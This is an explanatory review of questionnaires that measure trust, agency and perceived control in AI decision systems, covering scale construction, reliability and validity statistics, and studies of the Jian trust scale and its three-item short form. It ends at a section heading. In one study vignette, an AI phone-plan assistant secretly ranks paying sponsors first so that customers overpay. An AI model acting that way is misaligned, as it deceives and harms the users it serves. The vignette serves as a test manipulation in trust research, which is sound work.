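# Questionnaires for trust, agency and perceived control in high-stakes AI decision systems

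## What trust, agency and perceived control mean and how a questionnaire measures them

Researchers often use questionnaires to study how people work with automated systems. Respondents rate a series of statements, usually on a five- or seven-point scale, and the researcher combines the ratings into a score. The score represents something that can't be observed directly, such as how far a person trusts a system or how much control the person feels over it. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) traces research on trust in automation to fields such as aviation, banking, the military and manufacturing. Researchers now put similar statements to people who use, supervise or are affected by AI decision systems in medicine, lending, hiring and public benefits.

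Suppose a hospital runs software that reads chest scans and marks those likely to show a tumour. A radiologist looks at a marked scan, agrees with the software and signs the report. A colleague in charge of patient safety watches how the software performs across the department and can switch it off. The patient gets a diagnosis and an appointment for a biopsy. The radiologist is the operator, the safety lead is the overseer, and the patient is the decision subject. Each could rate statements about trust and about control, though hardly the same ones (the wording here is only illustrative):

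| Person | A statement about trust | A statement about agency or control |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist (operator) | "I expect this software to help me find tumours I would miss." | "The diagnosis in this report was my own decision." |
| Safety lead (overseer) | "I expect the software to keep working when we change scanners." | "I could stop the software in time to prevent harm." |
| Patient (decision subject) | "I expect the software to help my doctors get my diagnosis right." | "I could have had a doctor read my scan again without the software." |

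### Trust and what surrounds it

Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) gives the field's usual definition of trust, "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent can be a person or a machine. The uncertainty and vulnerability matter for research design. A radiologist who tries diagnostic software on old scans with known answers has nothing to lose, so ratings from such a trial arguably measure something weaker than trust.

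Lee and See deliberately define trust as an attitude. The best-known definition in research on trust between people, published by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman in 1995, instead describes it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. Lee and See follow the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, who argue that beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour if circumstances allow. "The software rarely misses a tumour" is a belief, "I trust the software" expresses an attitude, and "I would follow it if I were unsure" expresses an intention. Adding all three together in one score mixes beliefs with attitudes and intentions, which alone can make two trust scales disagree.

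Trustworthiness belongs to the system. It is whatever would justify trust, whether or not anyone notices it. For people, Mayer and colleagues summarised it as ability (skill in the relevant domain), integrity (keeping to principles that the trusting person accepts) and benevolence (meaning that person well). Lee and See use a parallel set for automation:

- Performance is what the system does: how reliably and how well it achieves the operator's goals. For the radiologist, this is the record of tumours found and missed.
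- Process is how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Software that had learned to recognise the type of scanner instead of the tumour could have a fine record and a bad process.
- Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether people are using it within that intent. Software built to sort urgent cases may be a poor basis for ruling cancer out.

According to Lee and See, trust that rests on only one of these is fragile. Respondents can report only how trustworthy the system seems to them, so the hospital has to measure its actual trustworthiness in other ways, such as checking its output against biopsies.

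People also differ in how readily they trust in general. Psychologists call this propensity to trust, or dispositional trust, and measure it with statements such as "I usually trust people until they give me a reason not to". The trait is fairly stable. Lee and See cite Rotter's Interpersonal Trust Scale, on which scores taken seven months apart correlated at .56. Propensity to trust matters most when a situation is ambiguous, and less as experience accumulates. It is also a poor measure of gullibility. In one experiment they describe, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, while low scorers detected 18.7%.

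Reliance is the behaviour of following a system's output or leaving a task to it. Researchers can observe it without a questionnaire by measuring how often people agree with the system, how quickly they decide and how much they delegate. Trust makes reliance more likely, but workload, available time and people's confidence in their own skill also affect it. A radiologist with a hundred scans to read in a morning may follow software she does not trust, while another may trust it completely and still read every scan twice because her department requires it.

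Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the system's trustworthiness. Overtrust is trust beyond what the system's capabilities justify. In one of Lee and See's examples, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Undertrust is less trust than the system's capabilities justify, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. (Lee and See call this "distrust", a word that other researchers use for active suspicion.) Lee and See also define resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Someone who gives nearly the same rating to a good system and a poor one has low resolution. Specificity is how closely trust follows a particular function or moment.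 A radiologist might rightly trust the software on large tumours and doubt it on small ones, and a single overall rating would not show the difference.

Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023) argue in *Trust in automated vehicles* that the goal should be calibrated trust, and they criticise studies that aim for as much trust as possible. They concede that researchers in their field more often judge calibration than quantify it. Quantifying it is difficult partly because trust and system performance are measured in different units. Nobody knows, for example, which rating out of seven is right for software that finds 88% of tumours. Researchers can more easily check whether ratings rise and fall as the system gets better and worse. This tests resolution, but it doesn't show whether everyone trusts the system too much.

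### Agency, perceived control and actual control

Sense of agency is the experience of causing one's own actions and, through them, events in the world. *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* (Kong, 2026) gives the example of flipping a switch and feeling that one made the room brighter. According to the comparator model, originally a theory of motor control, this feeling arises when the result of an action matches what the brain predicted and weakens when the result is unexpected.

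Kong separates the experience of agency into three levels. At the decision level, a person might report "I chose this option"; at the action level, "I controlled how my hand moved"; and at the outcome level, "I made the light turn on". Most laboratory work concerns outcomes, with participants pressing buttons that produce tones or flashes. The radiologist's hand moves as she wants and the report comes out as she typed it, so her sense of agency over action and outcome may be normal, but it is unclear whether the conclusion was hers. Kong argues that generative AI can influence people at the decision level, before they act, and that researchers have hardly begun to measure agency there. The three-level framework is a proposal with suggested experiments and has not been established as a three-factor structure.

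Psychologists also distinguish the feeling of agency, which is immediate and accompanies the movement, from the judgement of agency, which comes afterwards, when a person considers who caused what. *Predictive processes linking sense of agency and fatigue* describes the judgement as open to influence from beliefs, context and culture. A questionnaire can collect only judgements. Experimenters measure the feeling indirectly, mainly through intentional binding, the tendency to perceive the gap between one's own voluntary action and its effect as shorter than the gap between two events one had no part in. Kong reports that direct and indirect measures often fail to correlate, and that binding may reflect causality or predictability as much as intention, so it may not be suitable for validating an agency questionnaire.

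Perceived control is a belief about what one can do, whereas a sense of agency requires action. *The sense of agency in emerging technologies for human–computer integration* illustrates the difference with the example of lifting a weight. Someone can believe "I could lift that weight" without ever trying, but has a sense of agency over the weight's movement only when actually lifting it. For automated driving, Walker and colleagues define perceived behavioural control over automation as the expectation that the system will operate the vehicle and that the driver can regain control if they need or want to. They also include the driver's perceived ability to cope when the automation fails.

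This distinction determines which questions make sense for each person in the hospital. The radiologist has acted, so can be asked about agency. The safety lead may never have switched the software off, and the patient took no part in reading the scan. Both can have beliefs about what they could do, but if they haven't stopped the software or had the scan re-read, they have no such action to feel they caused.

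Actual control depends on facts about the system and the organisation around it, such as whether the off switch works, whether a correction reaches the patient's record, and whether there is time to make one. A safety lead who thinks an off switch works when nobody has connected it perceives control that does not exist, and a patient who never learns of the right to a second reading has some control without perceiving it. A rating of perceived control cannot show whether the person's belief is correct.

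### Building a scale

Scale construction starts with a definition, which is why the terms above need careful definitions. Boateng, Neilands and colleagues (2018) warn in *Best Practices for Developing and Validating Scales* that a scale built on a loose definition can miss important parts of its concept or pick up things that have little to do with it.

The researcher then writes many more items than the scale will need. Boateng and colleagues recommend at least twice the final number, while *Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales* (Stefana, Damiani and colleagues, 2025) recommends three or four times that number. Some items come from theory and older scales, others from interviews with the kind of people who will answer the questionnaire. A panel of experts reviews the items, and then perhaps five to fifteen people from the target group talk through how they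 understand each one. Respondents must have the information they need to answer. For example, a radiologist can rate "The software is consistent from day to day", but a patient who has seen a single result from it can only guess.

Researchers often include some reversed items ("I am wary of the software") to catch people who agree with everything. Stefana and colleagues advise using them sparingly, because they confuse some respondents and their phrasing alone can make one concept look like two. They also distinguish a scale, whose items are symptoms of one underlying quantity and so should rise and fall together, from an index, whose items are components of a total and need not correlate. A list of whether the patient knew about the software, could object to it and could get a second reading looks more like an index of available control, so most of the statistics below would be the wrong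 test for it.

Once the items are written, the researcher gives them to a large sample. Common rules of thumb are ten respondents per item, or 200 to 300 people, though the right number depends on how strongly the items correlate with one another. If people who agree with one statement tend to agree with certain others, some common quantity, called a factor, may lie behind those answers. The researcher uses exploratory factor analysis to look for the smallest set of factors that accounts for the correlations. Each item gets a loading, which in the simplest case is its correlation with the factor. An item that loads below .30 shares less than 9% of its variance with the factor (.30 squared is .09), and researchers usually drop it. To decide how many factors to keep, they compare the results with those from random data and consider which solution makes theoretical sense.

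Exploratory analysis yields only a hypothesis about the scale's structure. Confirmatory factor analysis tests it, preferably on new people. The researcher states beforehand which items belong to which factor and, in the standard version, sets all other loadings to zero. Such a model implies particular correlations. With a single factor, two items that load .80 and .70 should correlate .80 × .70 = .56. If they in fact correlate .75, the model has missed something they share. Fit indices summarise such discrepancies over the whole scale. The descriptions and cut-offs below follow Boateng and colleagues:

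- RMSEA, the root mean square error of approximation, is an estimate of the gap between the covariances (unstandardised correlations) that the model implies and those in the population, per degree of freedom. The usual requirement is .06 or lower.
- SRMR, the standardised root mean square residual, is roughly the average gap between the correlations in the data and those the model predicts. It should be at most .08.
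- CFI, the comparative fit index, expresses how much better the model fits than a baseline model, normally one in which the items have nothing to do with each other. It should be at least .95.

These cut-offs are only rough guides. Some statisticians accept an RMSEA of up to .08 as fair. Stefana and colleagues point out that the familiar cut-offs came from simulations of particular kinds of faulty model and may not apply to simpler ones, such as a model with one factor. They recommend simulating cut-offs for the model at hand. Testing whether items measure one thing also requires at least four items. Three items have only three correlations between them, and a one-factor model has three loadings to adjust, so it will normally reproduce the correlations perfectly whatever the items are about.

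### Reliability

Reliability is the consistency of a score. The statistic that researchers report most often is Cronbach's alpha, and its standardised form needs only two numbers, the count of items *k* and their mean correlation *r*:

α = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

*Cronbach's Alpha and Semantic Overlap Between Items* (Alkhadim, 2022) calculates alpha for a three-item motivation scale with a mean correlation of .749 between items. The formula gives 2.247 / 2.498, or about .90. By common convention, .70 is adequate, .80 good and .90 excellent. Alpha can also be thought of as the average result of comparing two halves of the scale, across every possible way of splitting it.

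A high alpha does not show that a scale measures one thing, partly because alpha rises with the number of items. With a mean correlation of .30 between items, three items give an alpha of .56, six give .72 and twelve give .84. The mean can also hide separate clusters of items. For example, a twelve-item scale might have six items about trust in the software and six about job satisfaction, with correlations of .60 within each set and zero across the sets. The mean over all 66 pairs is then .27, and alpha is .82. That value is usually labelled good, but the total score is meaningless because it adds together two unrelated things. Cortina (1993), in *What Is Coefficient Alpha?*, calculated alpha for hypothetical tests of different lengths and numbers of dimensions, and Panayides, in *Coefficient Alpha*, found high values for multidimensional tests in real educational data.

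Leppink and Pérez-Fuster (2017) point out in *We need more replication research* that Cronbach's alpha assumes the items measure the same variable, so it cannot be evidence that they do. Factor analysis has to come first. Researchers still make the mistake of treating alpha as such evidence. *Cronbach's alpha in mathematics education research* quotes a study in which researchers took alphas of .90 to .92 as a sign that their instrument measured one construct.

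Near-duplicate items also inflate alpha. "The software is reliable" and "The software is dependable" will correlate strongly because they mean almost the same thing, and a scale full of such pairs can score above .90 while covering only a small part of trust. Shortening a scale by keeping the items that maximise alpha risks producing this kind of narrow, repetitive scale.

Many methodologists now prefer McDonald's omega, which uses the factor loadings and so allows some items to be better indicators than others. For standardised items with one factor and loadings λ,

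ω = (Σλ)² / ((Σλ)² + Σ(1 − λ²))

which is the share of the variance in the total score that comes from the factor. Alpha matches this only if all items reflect the factor equally well, which they rarely do. It still has defenders. Sijtsma and Pfadt (2021), in *Part II*, argue that a lower bound on reliability is useful to know even when that condition fails. Stefana and colleagues recommend reporting both, partly so that readers can compare new scales with old ones. Omega in this form still presupposes the one-factor model, so it does not remove the need to test that model.

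Neither coefficient shows whether people would give the same answers next week. Leppink and Pérez-Fuster imagine tired respondents who each pick a number at random and give it as the answer to every item, then do the same half an hour later with a new number. Alpha is a perfect 1 both times, but retest reliability, measured by the correlation between the two sets of scores, is near zero. Retest reliability is harder to interpret for trust, because trust is supposed to change with experience. Walker and colleagues describe a study in which 15 drivers used adaptive cruise control on ten drives over two months. Their scores on the Jian scale, a 12-item trust questionnaire from 2000, rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. Early changes in scores would therefore reflect learning, while changes after the fifth drive would look more like measurement error.

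Reliability also limits conclusions about an individual. The standard error of measurement is the standard deviation of the scores multiplied by the square root of one minus the reliability. On a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1 and a reliability of .80, it is about 0.45, so a radiologist who scores 5.0 could plausibly have a true score anywhere from 4.1 to 5.9. That is precise enough for comparing departments, but it is a weak basis for deciding that this radiologist trusts the software too much.

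### Validity

A score can be perfectly consistent and still measure the wrong thing. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting the score as a measure of what the researcher intended, and there are several kinds of evidence. Content validity concerns whether the items cover the whole concept and nothing else, as judged by experts and members of the target group. By Lee and See's account of the bases of trust, a trust scale with ten items about accuracy and none about how the system works or what it is for would have poor content validity, even if its alpha were high.

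Researchers test convergent validity by looking for a strong correlation with other measures of the same concept, and discriminant validity by looking for weak correlations with measures of different concepts. If scores for trust in the scan-reading software correlated .90 with scores for liking new technology, the hospital would have reason to suspect that it had measured liking for technology rather than trust. Researchers can also compare groups that ought to differ. Boateng and colleagues did this with a questionnaire on household water insecurity in Kenya, and found higher scores in homes whose drinking water contained *E. coli*.

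Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts something later, and for trust the natural thing to forecast is reliance. But if workload, time and self-confidence also determine reliance, as Lee and See hold, a weak correlation is ambiguous. The scale may be poor, or something other than trust may have decided whether people relied on the system. A fair test needs a setting in which people are free to accept or reject the system's advice and have time to do either. A scale of perceived control measures how much control people believe they have, so a valid scale can give high scores to people who have none, and comparing its scores with people's actual control does not test its validity.

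All this evidence applies to using the scale with particular people and a particular system. If radiologists average 5 and patients average 4, the hospital can conclude that patients trust the software less only if the items work the same way in both groups. This property is called measurement invariance, and researchers have to test for it separately.

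## The case for one general trust scale

The simplest way to compare trust in different systems is to ask the same questions about all of them. If a hospital uses one questionnaire for its scan-reading software and another for its triage software, a difference in scores may come from the wording rather than the systems. The same problem arises when separate studies use different questionnaires. With a common scale, researchers could combine results from medicine, lending and driving, and a team planning an experiment could look up how far scores usually fall when a system gets worse.

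Research on trust in automation, by contrast, uses many different questionnaires. *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model* (Razin and Feigh, 2023) reviewed 173 experiments on trust in robots, computers and automation, published up to June 2021, and found 62 different questionnaires. In about a third of the experiments, researchers had developed their own. About one in eight experiments used a single question, and about as many used two. The Jian scale was the most common questionnaire, appearing in 21.7% of the sample.

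Lee and See's definition of trust does not mention any particular technology, so in principle one set of questions could cover both a credit model and a self-driving car. A scale that many teams already use has an advantage, because researchers can compare new scores with old ones. The scale also needs to be short, because trust changes with experience and researchers have to measure it repeatedly. A radiologist is unlikely to answer 40 questions after every tenth scan. Most importantly, scores have to rise and fall with the quality of the system.

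McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) provide the fullest evidence on these last two points in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*. They tested the Jian scale on descriptions of AI systems, then cut it from twelve items to three to create the Short Trust in Automation Scale (S-TIAS). They were following the advice of Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) that researchers who need a quick measure should take items from a validated scale instead of inventing their own. That advice appears in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a review of questionnaire, behavioural and physiological measures.

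### How Jian and colleagues built the scale

The Jian scale began as a project for the US Air Force Research Laboratory. In the project's report, *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) objected that earlier questionnaires reflected their authors' own theories of trust. Nobody had tested whether people think of trust in machines as they think of trust in other people, or whether distrust is simply the opposite of trust. The researchers started from the words people associate with trust, using a procedure that one of them had helped develop for measuring comfort in chairs.

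The researchers first asked seven graduate students of linguistics or English to describe trust and distrust in writing. The students also classified 138 words from dictionaries, thesauruses and older questionnaires as positively related, negatively related or unrelated to trust. The researchers added 38 words from the students' descriptions. They then dropped words that at least four students had called unrelated in every context, and words such as "assertion", where students disagreed about whether the relation was positive or negative. They kept words from older questionnaires regardless, including "familiarity". The report gives 60 deletions and a final list of 96 words, but 138 plus 38 minus 60 is 116.

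Next, 120 students rated how closely each of the 96 words was related to trust or to distrust. Some rated the words for trust between people, some for trust in automated systems and some for trust in general. For automated systems, the words' average trust ratings correlated −.95 with their average distrust ratings. Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust are opposites and that one scale can cover both. Researchers disagree about whether a person can trust and distrust the same system at once, and this result about the meanings of words does not settle the question. For each of the three kinds of trust, Jian and colleagues kept the ten words most positively related to trust and the ten most negatively related. Removing duplicates left 15 of each.

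In the last step, 30 people rated all 435 pairs of 30 words from "totally different" to "almost the same", which took one to two hours. Only ten of them rated the words with automated systems in mind. Jian and colleagues considered ten enough because the average ratings hardly changed after they added the eighth or ninth person.

They then ran a cluster analysis, which repeatedly merges the most similar words or groups of words until everything is in one tree. The researcher chooses where to cut the tree into groups. Jian and colleagues aimed for roughly the 11 to 13 groups that a factor analysis of the earlier ratings had suggested. They ended up with 12 and wrote one statement for each.

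The table lists the statements and the words they are based on. Respondents rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). To get a single trust score, researchers reverse the ratings of the first five statements and average all twelve. The last column, from later work by McGrath and colleagues, gives the correlation between each statement's rating and the total of the other eleven, as a range over six sets of respondents.

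| No. | Statement | Words behind it | Correlation with the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system is deceptive | betray, cheat, deception, falsity, lie, misleading, phony | .62–.89 |
| 2 | The system behaves in an underhanded manner | sneaky, steal | .46–.76 |
| 3 | I am suspicious of the system's intent, action, or output | distrust, mistrust, suspicion | .68–.81 |
| 4 | I am wary of the system | beware | .71–.86 |
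| 5 | The system's action will have a harmful or injurious outcome | cruel, harm | .57–.74 |
| 6 | I am confident in the system | assurance, confidence | .83–.93 |
| 7 | The system provides security | security | .54–.82 |
| 8 | The system has integrity | honor, integrity | .63–.78 |
| 9 | The system is dependable | fidelity, loyalty | .75–.90 |
| 10 | The system is reliable | friendship, honesty, love, promise, reliability, trustworthy | .76–.88 |
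| 11 | I can trust the system | entrust | .84–.91 |
| 12 | I am familiar with the system | familiarity | .33–.39 |

Familiarity is the item that most obviously doesn't fit, because a radiologist can know a piece of software very well and distrust it for that reason. An early sign of the problem was that the word formed its own group in every cluster analysis, even though the 120 raters placed it among the five most closely related to trust in automated systems.

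The method also shaped what the scale leaves out. Razin and Feigh note that ranking words by how strongly they were associated favoured emotionally charged ones, so "love" and "cheat" were kept while "competence" and "predictability" were not. They read the scale as mostly about whether a system is on the user's side and follows the rules, yet researchers often use it to measure trust in a system's abilities. None of the twelve statements is about how the system works, which Lee and See consider one of the bases of trust.

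### What the original work left untested

Reviewers for George Mason University's database of human–robot interaction scales gave the original paper six of thirteen points (46%) on their checklist. They credited it for explaining where the words came from and how the researchers shortened the list, but marked it down for not defining trust, having too few participants for the number of words, and not testing the scale's reliability or validity.

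The reviewers' most serious comment is that participants rated only words. They found no account of how the words became statements, and no sign that anyone had tested the statements. When rating an actual machine, people may respond differently to "I am wary of the system" than to "beware".

Jian and colleagues called their scale "proposed" and described the test it still needed. Researchers would have people work with an automated system, make the system worse, and check whether people's ratings and use of it both fell. The 46% score is for one paper and counts every checklist item equally. It doesn't include what other researchers later learned about the scale.

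Like the database reviewers, Razin and Feigh noticed that the word groups behind the twelve statements match the diagram labelled as trust between people, not the one labelled as trust in machines. In the machine diagram, "reliability" sits with "security", and "loyalty" sits with "honesty" and "trustworthy". Razin and Feigh conclude that the scale has the wrong items for machines and suggest replacements such as "The system is loyal".

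But Jian and colleagues may have swapped the captions. They write that "fidelity" stood alone for trust between people and joined "loyalty" for trust in machines, and that "suspicion" joined "distrust" and "mistrust" for machines. The diagrams show both patterns reversed. If they did swap the captions, the items are correct. The practical effect is probably modest either way, since the order of the words in the two analyses correlated .89.

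Another criticism is that the questionnaire may bias people's answers. In *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) found a skew towards positive ratings. They also counted at least 100 reports that used the scale unaltered, so the bias could affect much of the literature.

How much this bias matters depends on how the ratings are used. If the questionnaire raises ratings of every system by the same amount, a comparison between two systems is still sound. But a hospital that gets an average of 4.6 cannot conclude that its staff trust the software just because 4.6 is above the midpoint of 4. The bias also makes it even harder to say what rating a given system should get.

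### Four studies with AI systems

McGrath and colleagues did much of the testing that the original work lacked. They ran four online studies, with 270, 270, 182 and 180 American participants. Participants read a short description, or vignette, of an AI system they had supposedly used before. Half read about a good system and half about a bad one.

In the first and third studies, the systems differed in performance. For example, an assistant on a comparison website recommended a phone plan with poor reception and too little data, and the customer was stuck with it for six months. In the second and fourth studies, the systems differed in integrity. The assistant put plans from paying sponsors at the top of the list without saying so, and the customer paid more than necessary. In the good versions, the assistant listed the best plans first.

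The table gives the average scores. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. By convention, a *d* of .8 counts as large. If scores are normally distributed, a *d* of 2 means that about 98% of the people who read about the good system would score above the average for the bad one.

| Study | What differed | System | Scale | Bad version | Good version | *d* |
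|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Performance | Self-driving car | Full | 2.95 | 4.55 | 1.6 |
| 1 | Performance | Phone-plan assistant | Full | 3.38 | 5.03 | 1.9 |
| 1 | Performance | Medical diagnosis app | Full | 2.66 | 4.66 | 1.9 |
| 2 | Integrity | Self-driving car | Full | 3.03 | 4.78 | 1.6 |
| 2 | Integrity | Phone-plan assistant | Full | 2.83 | 5.09 | 2.5 |
| 2 | Integrity | Airline booking app | Full | 3.18 | 4.83 | 1.5 |
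| 3 | Performance | Phone-plan assistant | Full | 3.45 | 5.05 | 1.6 |
| 3 | Performance | Phone-plan assistant | S-TIAS | 2.66 | 5.22 | 2.1 |
| 4 | Integrity | Phone-plan assistant | Full | 3.19 | 4.79 | 1.8 |
| 4 | Integrity | Phone-plan assistant | S-TIAS | 2.92 | 5.30 | 1.9 |

These effects are very large and appear for every system and both kinds of fault. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, also found a large effect of system quality among 1,485 people who watched videos of chatbots and automated vehicles, although a single-factor model fitted their answers badly. On present evidence, people who see a clearly bad system score it much lower on the Jian scale than people who see a good one.

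The test was easy, though. A customer stuck for six months with a useless phone plan has an obvious reason not to trust whatever recommended it. Operators in a hospital or a bank face subtler differences, such as software that finds 88% of tumours one year and 84% the next, and the vignettes don't show that scores would change in response to a difference that small. Participants also had nothing to lose. People in a pilot study saw some risk in the situations, but only to an imaginary customer.

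The two versions of the scale give different scores for the same system. In the third study, the badly performing assistant averaged 3.45 on the full scale and 2.66 on the short one, probably because the full scale includes statements about deception and underhanded behaviour. An assistant can be incompetent without being deceitful, so people disagree with those statements, and reverse scoring counts their disagreement as trust. Because the scores differ, researchers cannot pool raw scores from the two versions, which limits how well they can combine results across studies, as a common scale is supposed to allow.

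McGrath and colleagues also expected trust in the described system to correlate with a general readiness to trust. Readiness to trust other people correlated weakly with the full scale, from −.01 to .26 across the four studies, and only the correlation for the phone-plan assistant in the second study was statistically significant. The correlations for readiness to trust machines were higher, from .13 to .58.

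The link with trust in machines was usually stronger among people who had read about a good system. In the first study, it ranged from .41 to .67 for systems that performed well and from −.09 to .15 for those that performed badly. The authors suggest that unrealistically high expectations of machines may matter more than general trust once a system has failed. A simpler explanation is that disposition has little effect when a system has clearly failed, which fits Lee and See's view that disposition matters most when the situation is ambiguous. Under either explanation, the weak link with trust in people is little reason to doubt the scale, because a measure of trust in one particular system should not mainly reflect how trusting the respondent is.

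The scores also predicted whether people said they would follow the system's recommendations. McGrath and colleagues ran a regression, entering age, gender and education first, then both kinds of readiness to trust, then which version the person had read, and finally the trust score. The complete models explained between 70% and 88% of the variance in intentions. In the third study, adding the trust score raised the explained variance by 27 percentage points for the full scale and 23 for the S-TIAS. In the fourth, it added 19 points for the full scale and 37 for the S-TIAS.

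Figures this high are partly a warning that the trust and intention questions may measure the same thing. In the fourth study, the model with the S-TIAS explained 88% of the variance, which corresponds to a correlation of about .94 between predicted and reported intentions. The intention questions included "I would follow the system's recommendation", and participants answered them in the same seven-point format just after rating statements such as "I can trust the AI assistant".

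No participant in the four studies used an AI system, so the studies did not measure behaviour such as accepting or overriding its advice. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that people do not always act on their intentions and call for studies of what people do with AI systems.

### Three items that nearly repeat one another

To build the S-TIAS, McGrath and colleagues compared the twelve items on four statistics from the first two studies:

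- how strongly the item correlated with the total of the other items
- Cronbach's alpha for the scale without the item
- the average correlation among the remaining items
- how strongly the item correlated with the intention to follow the system

Items 6, 10 and 11, on whether respondents feel confident in the system, find it reliable and can trust it, performed best. All three are close to the core meaning of trust. No item about honesty, harm or intent was among the best performers.

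The S-TIAS had an alpha of .97 in both later studies. Turning the formula for standardised alpha around gives the average correlation *r* between items from alpha and the number of items *k*:

*r* = α / (*k* − (*k* − 1)·α)

For the S-TIAS, an alpha of .97 implies an average correlation between items of .97 / (3 − 1.94), or about .92. For the full scale, which had an alpha of .94 in the first two studies, the average is .94 / (12 − 10.34), or about .57. The published item statistics support the second figure. When McGrath and colleagues left out one item at a time, the average correlation among the other eleven was between .48 and .65.

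The full scale and the S-TIAS have nearly the same alpha, but their items overlap to very different degrees. The full scale reaches .94 because it has twelve moderately related items, and the S-TIAS reaches .97 because its three items are almost interchangeable. At a correlation of .92, any two of those three items share about 84% of their variance. Razin and Feigh suggest a general range of .15 to .50 for the average correlation between items, and they treat an alpha above .95, or on a stricter view .90, as a sign of redundancy. The full scale's average correlation is slightly above that range, and the S-TIAS's is far above it.

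Some of the overlap comes from the experiment's design. Half of the respondents read about a good system and half about a bad one, which moves all three ratings up or down together. The published alpha appears to cover both halves. If it does, and the three items respond equally to the difference between the systems, the correlation among people who read the same description is nearer .83, which is still very high.

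The second and third questions therefore add little. By the same formula, a single item from the S-TIAS would have a reliability of about .92 in these data, against .97 for all three. McGrath and colleagues say they plan to report on a single-item measure, and their figures suggest it could detect large differences nearly as well as all three items. That would help researchers who want to interrupt people every few minutes to measure trust.

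A drawback of the three-item scale is that its score does not show why trust has changed. In the fourth study, S-TIAS scores fell after a breach of integrity even though no item mentions integrity, presumably because overall trust fell with it. But suppose the radiologists' average drops from 5.5 to 4 over a month. They may have seen the software miss tumours, or they may have read that its maker sells patient data. The first problem calls for a technical fix and the second for a new contract, but the score would not show which one had occurred. The full scale at least includes some items about intent and harm.

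The way McGrath and colleagues chose the items also weakens part of the later evidence. They selected items partly for their strong correlation with intentions, then tested the finished scale partly on how well it predicted intentions. The third and fourth studies used new participants, which rules out a lucky sample, but an independent criterion would have to be something other than the same kind of intention question.

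### Other general questionnaires

Several other questionnaires are general enough for many kinds of system. Madsen and Gregor published their Human-Computer Trust scale in the same year as the Jian scale. Körber's Trust in Automation questionnaire followed in 2018. Wojton and colleagues introduced the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) in 2020. Malle and Ullman developed the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT), mainly for robots. McGrath and colleagues used Merritt's propensity scale to measure readiness to trust machines.

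| Questionnaire | Items | What it covers | Evidence and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madsen and Gregor | 25 | Reliability, technical competence, understandability, faith, personal attachment | 75 people in the original study; the analysis gave five factors, but not the five proposed |
| Körber | 19 | Competence, predictability, the developers' intentions, familiarity, propensity to trust, overall trust | 152 people over two rounds; the analysis supported four factors |
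| TOAST | 9 | How well the user understands the system, and how well it performs | 331 people; Razin and Feigh judge the reported reliability and validity sufficient |
| MDMT | 16 in the first version | Whether the system is reliable, capable, ethical and sincere | Separates moral trust from trust in performance; Razin and Feigh mention it without grading it |
| Merritt's propensity scale | 6 | Readiness to trust machines in general | Alpha of .90 to .91 in the studies by McGrath and colleagues; does not measure trust in a particular system |

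None of these is a clear winner. Körber's is among the better documented, and the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* page gives it 62% on the checklist that gave the Jian scale 46%. Körber defined trust, tested actual statements and reported reliability and validity, but added two items after the analysis. Körber's definition of trust, a willingness to be vulnerable to the system's actions, is closer to Mayer and colleagues' than to Lee and See's. Scores from Körber's questionnaire and the Jian scale may therefore differ for reasons unrelated to the system.

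Razin and Feigh argue that trust questionnaires differ less than they seem to. They compared 25 questionnaires that divide trust into factors and have adequate supporting evidence, and sorted the factors into ten groups. The most common group, belief in the system's capability, appeared in 76% of the questionnaires. Belief that the system will support the user's goals appeared in 60%, an overall judgement of trust in 56%, a sense of mutual understanding between user and system in 48%, and belief that the system will follow rules and norms in 36%. The other groups were general faith in technology, familiarity, resemblance to known situations, emotional response and the intention to use the system.

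They then combined the statistical results of 15 studies to see how these factors relate. Overall trust had a partial correlation of .63 with the intention to use a system, the strongest link to intention that they found. (A partial correlation measures how closely two things are related after allowing for other predictors.) This supports using a short general scale, since people seem to combine more specific beliefs into overall trust before they decide what to do. But capability, conformity to rules and support for the user's goals had similar partial correlations with overall trust, of .47, .40 and.37. Each of these beliefs was related to overall trust separately from the others, so a questionnaire about performance alone would miss much of what affects overall trust.

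The synthesis is less settled than "converging" in its title implies. Razin and Feigh used their own judgement to decide which factors from different questionnaires belong together. Of the 29 relationships they examined, 15 rest on a single source. Only nine have three or more sources, and in seven of those the results varied widely.

For a quick measure of overall trust, they prefer another of Merritt's scales, with six items on trust in a specific system, because they doubt the validity of the items in the Jian scale. For a fuller picture, they recommend a questionnaire that McKnight and colleagues published in 2011, or Körber's if time is short. McGrath and colleagues published their studies two years after this advice. Those studies address the complaint about missing tests better than the complaint about content.

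A scale can be popular and sensitive without its scores being comparable across systems. In the first study by McGrath and colleagues, the well-performing medical app averaged 4.66 and the well-performing car 4.55. These scores show similar trust only if people use the items the same way for both. "Reliable" might mean "rarely misses an illness" for the app and "never brakes unnecessarily" for the car, and "provides security" might suggest data protection in one case and crash safety in the other. Checking this requires a test of measurement invariance, which McGrath and colleagues did not report. Their results support comparing good and bad versions of one system much more strongly than ranking different systems.

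## The case for trust scales made for AI or for one domain

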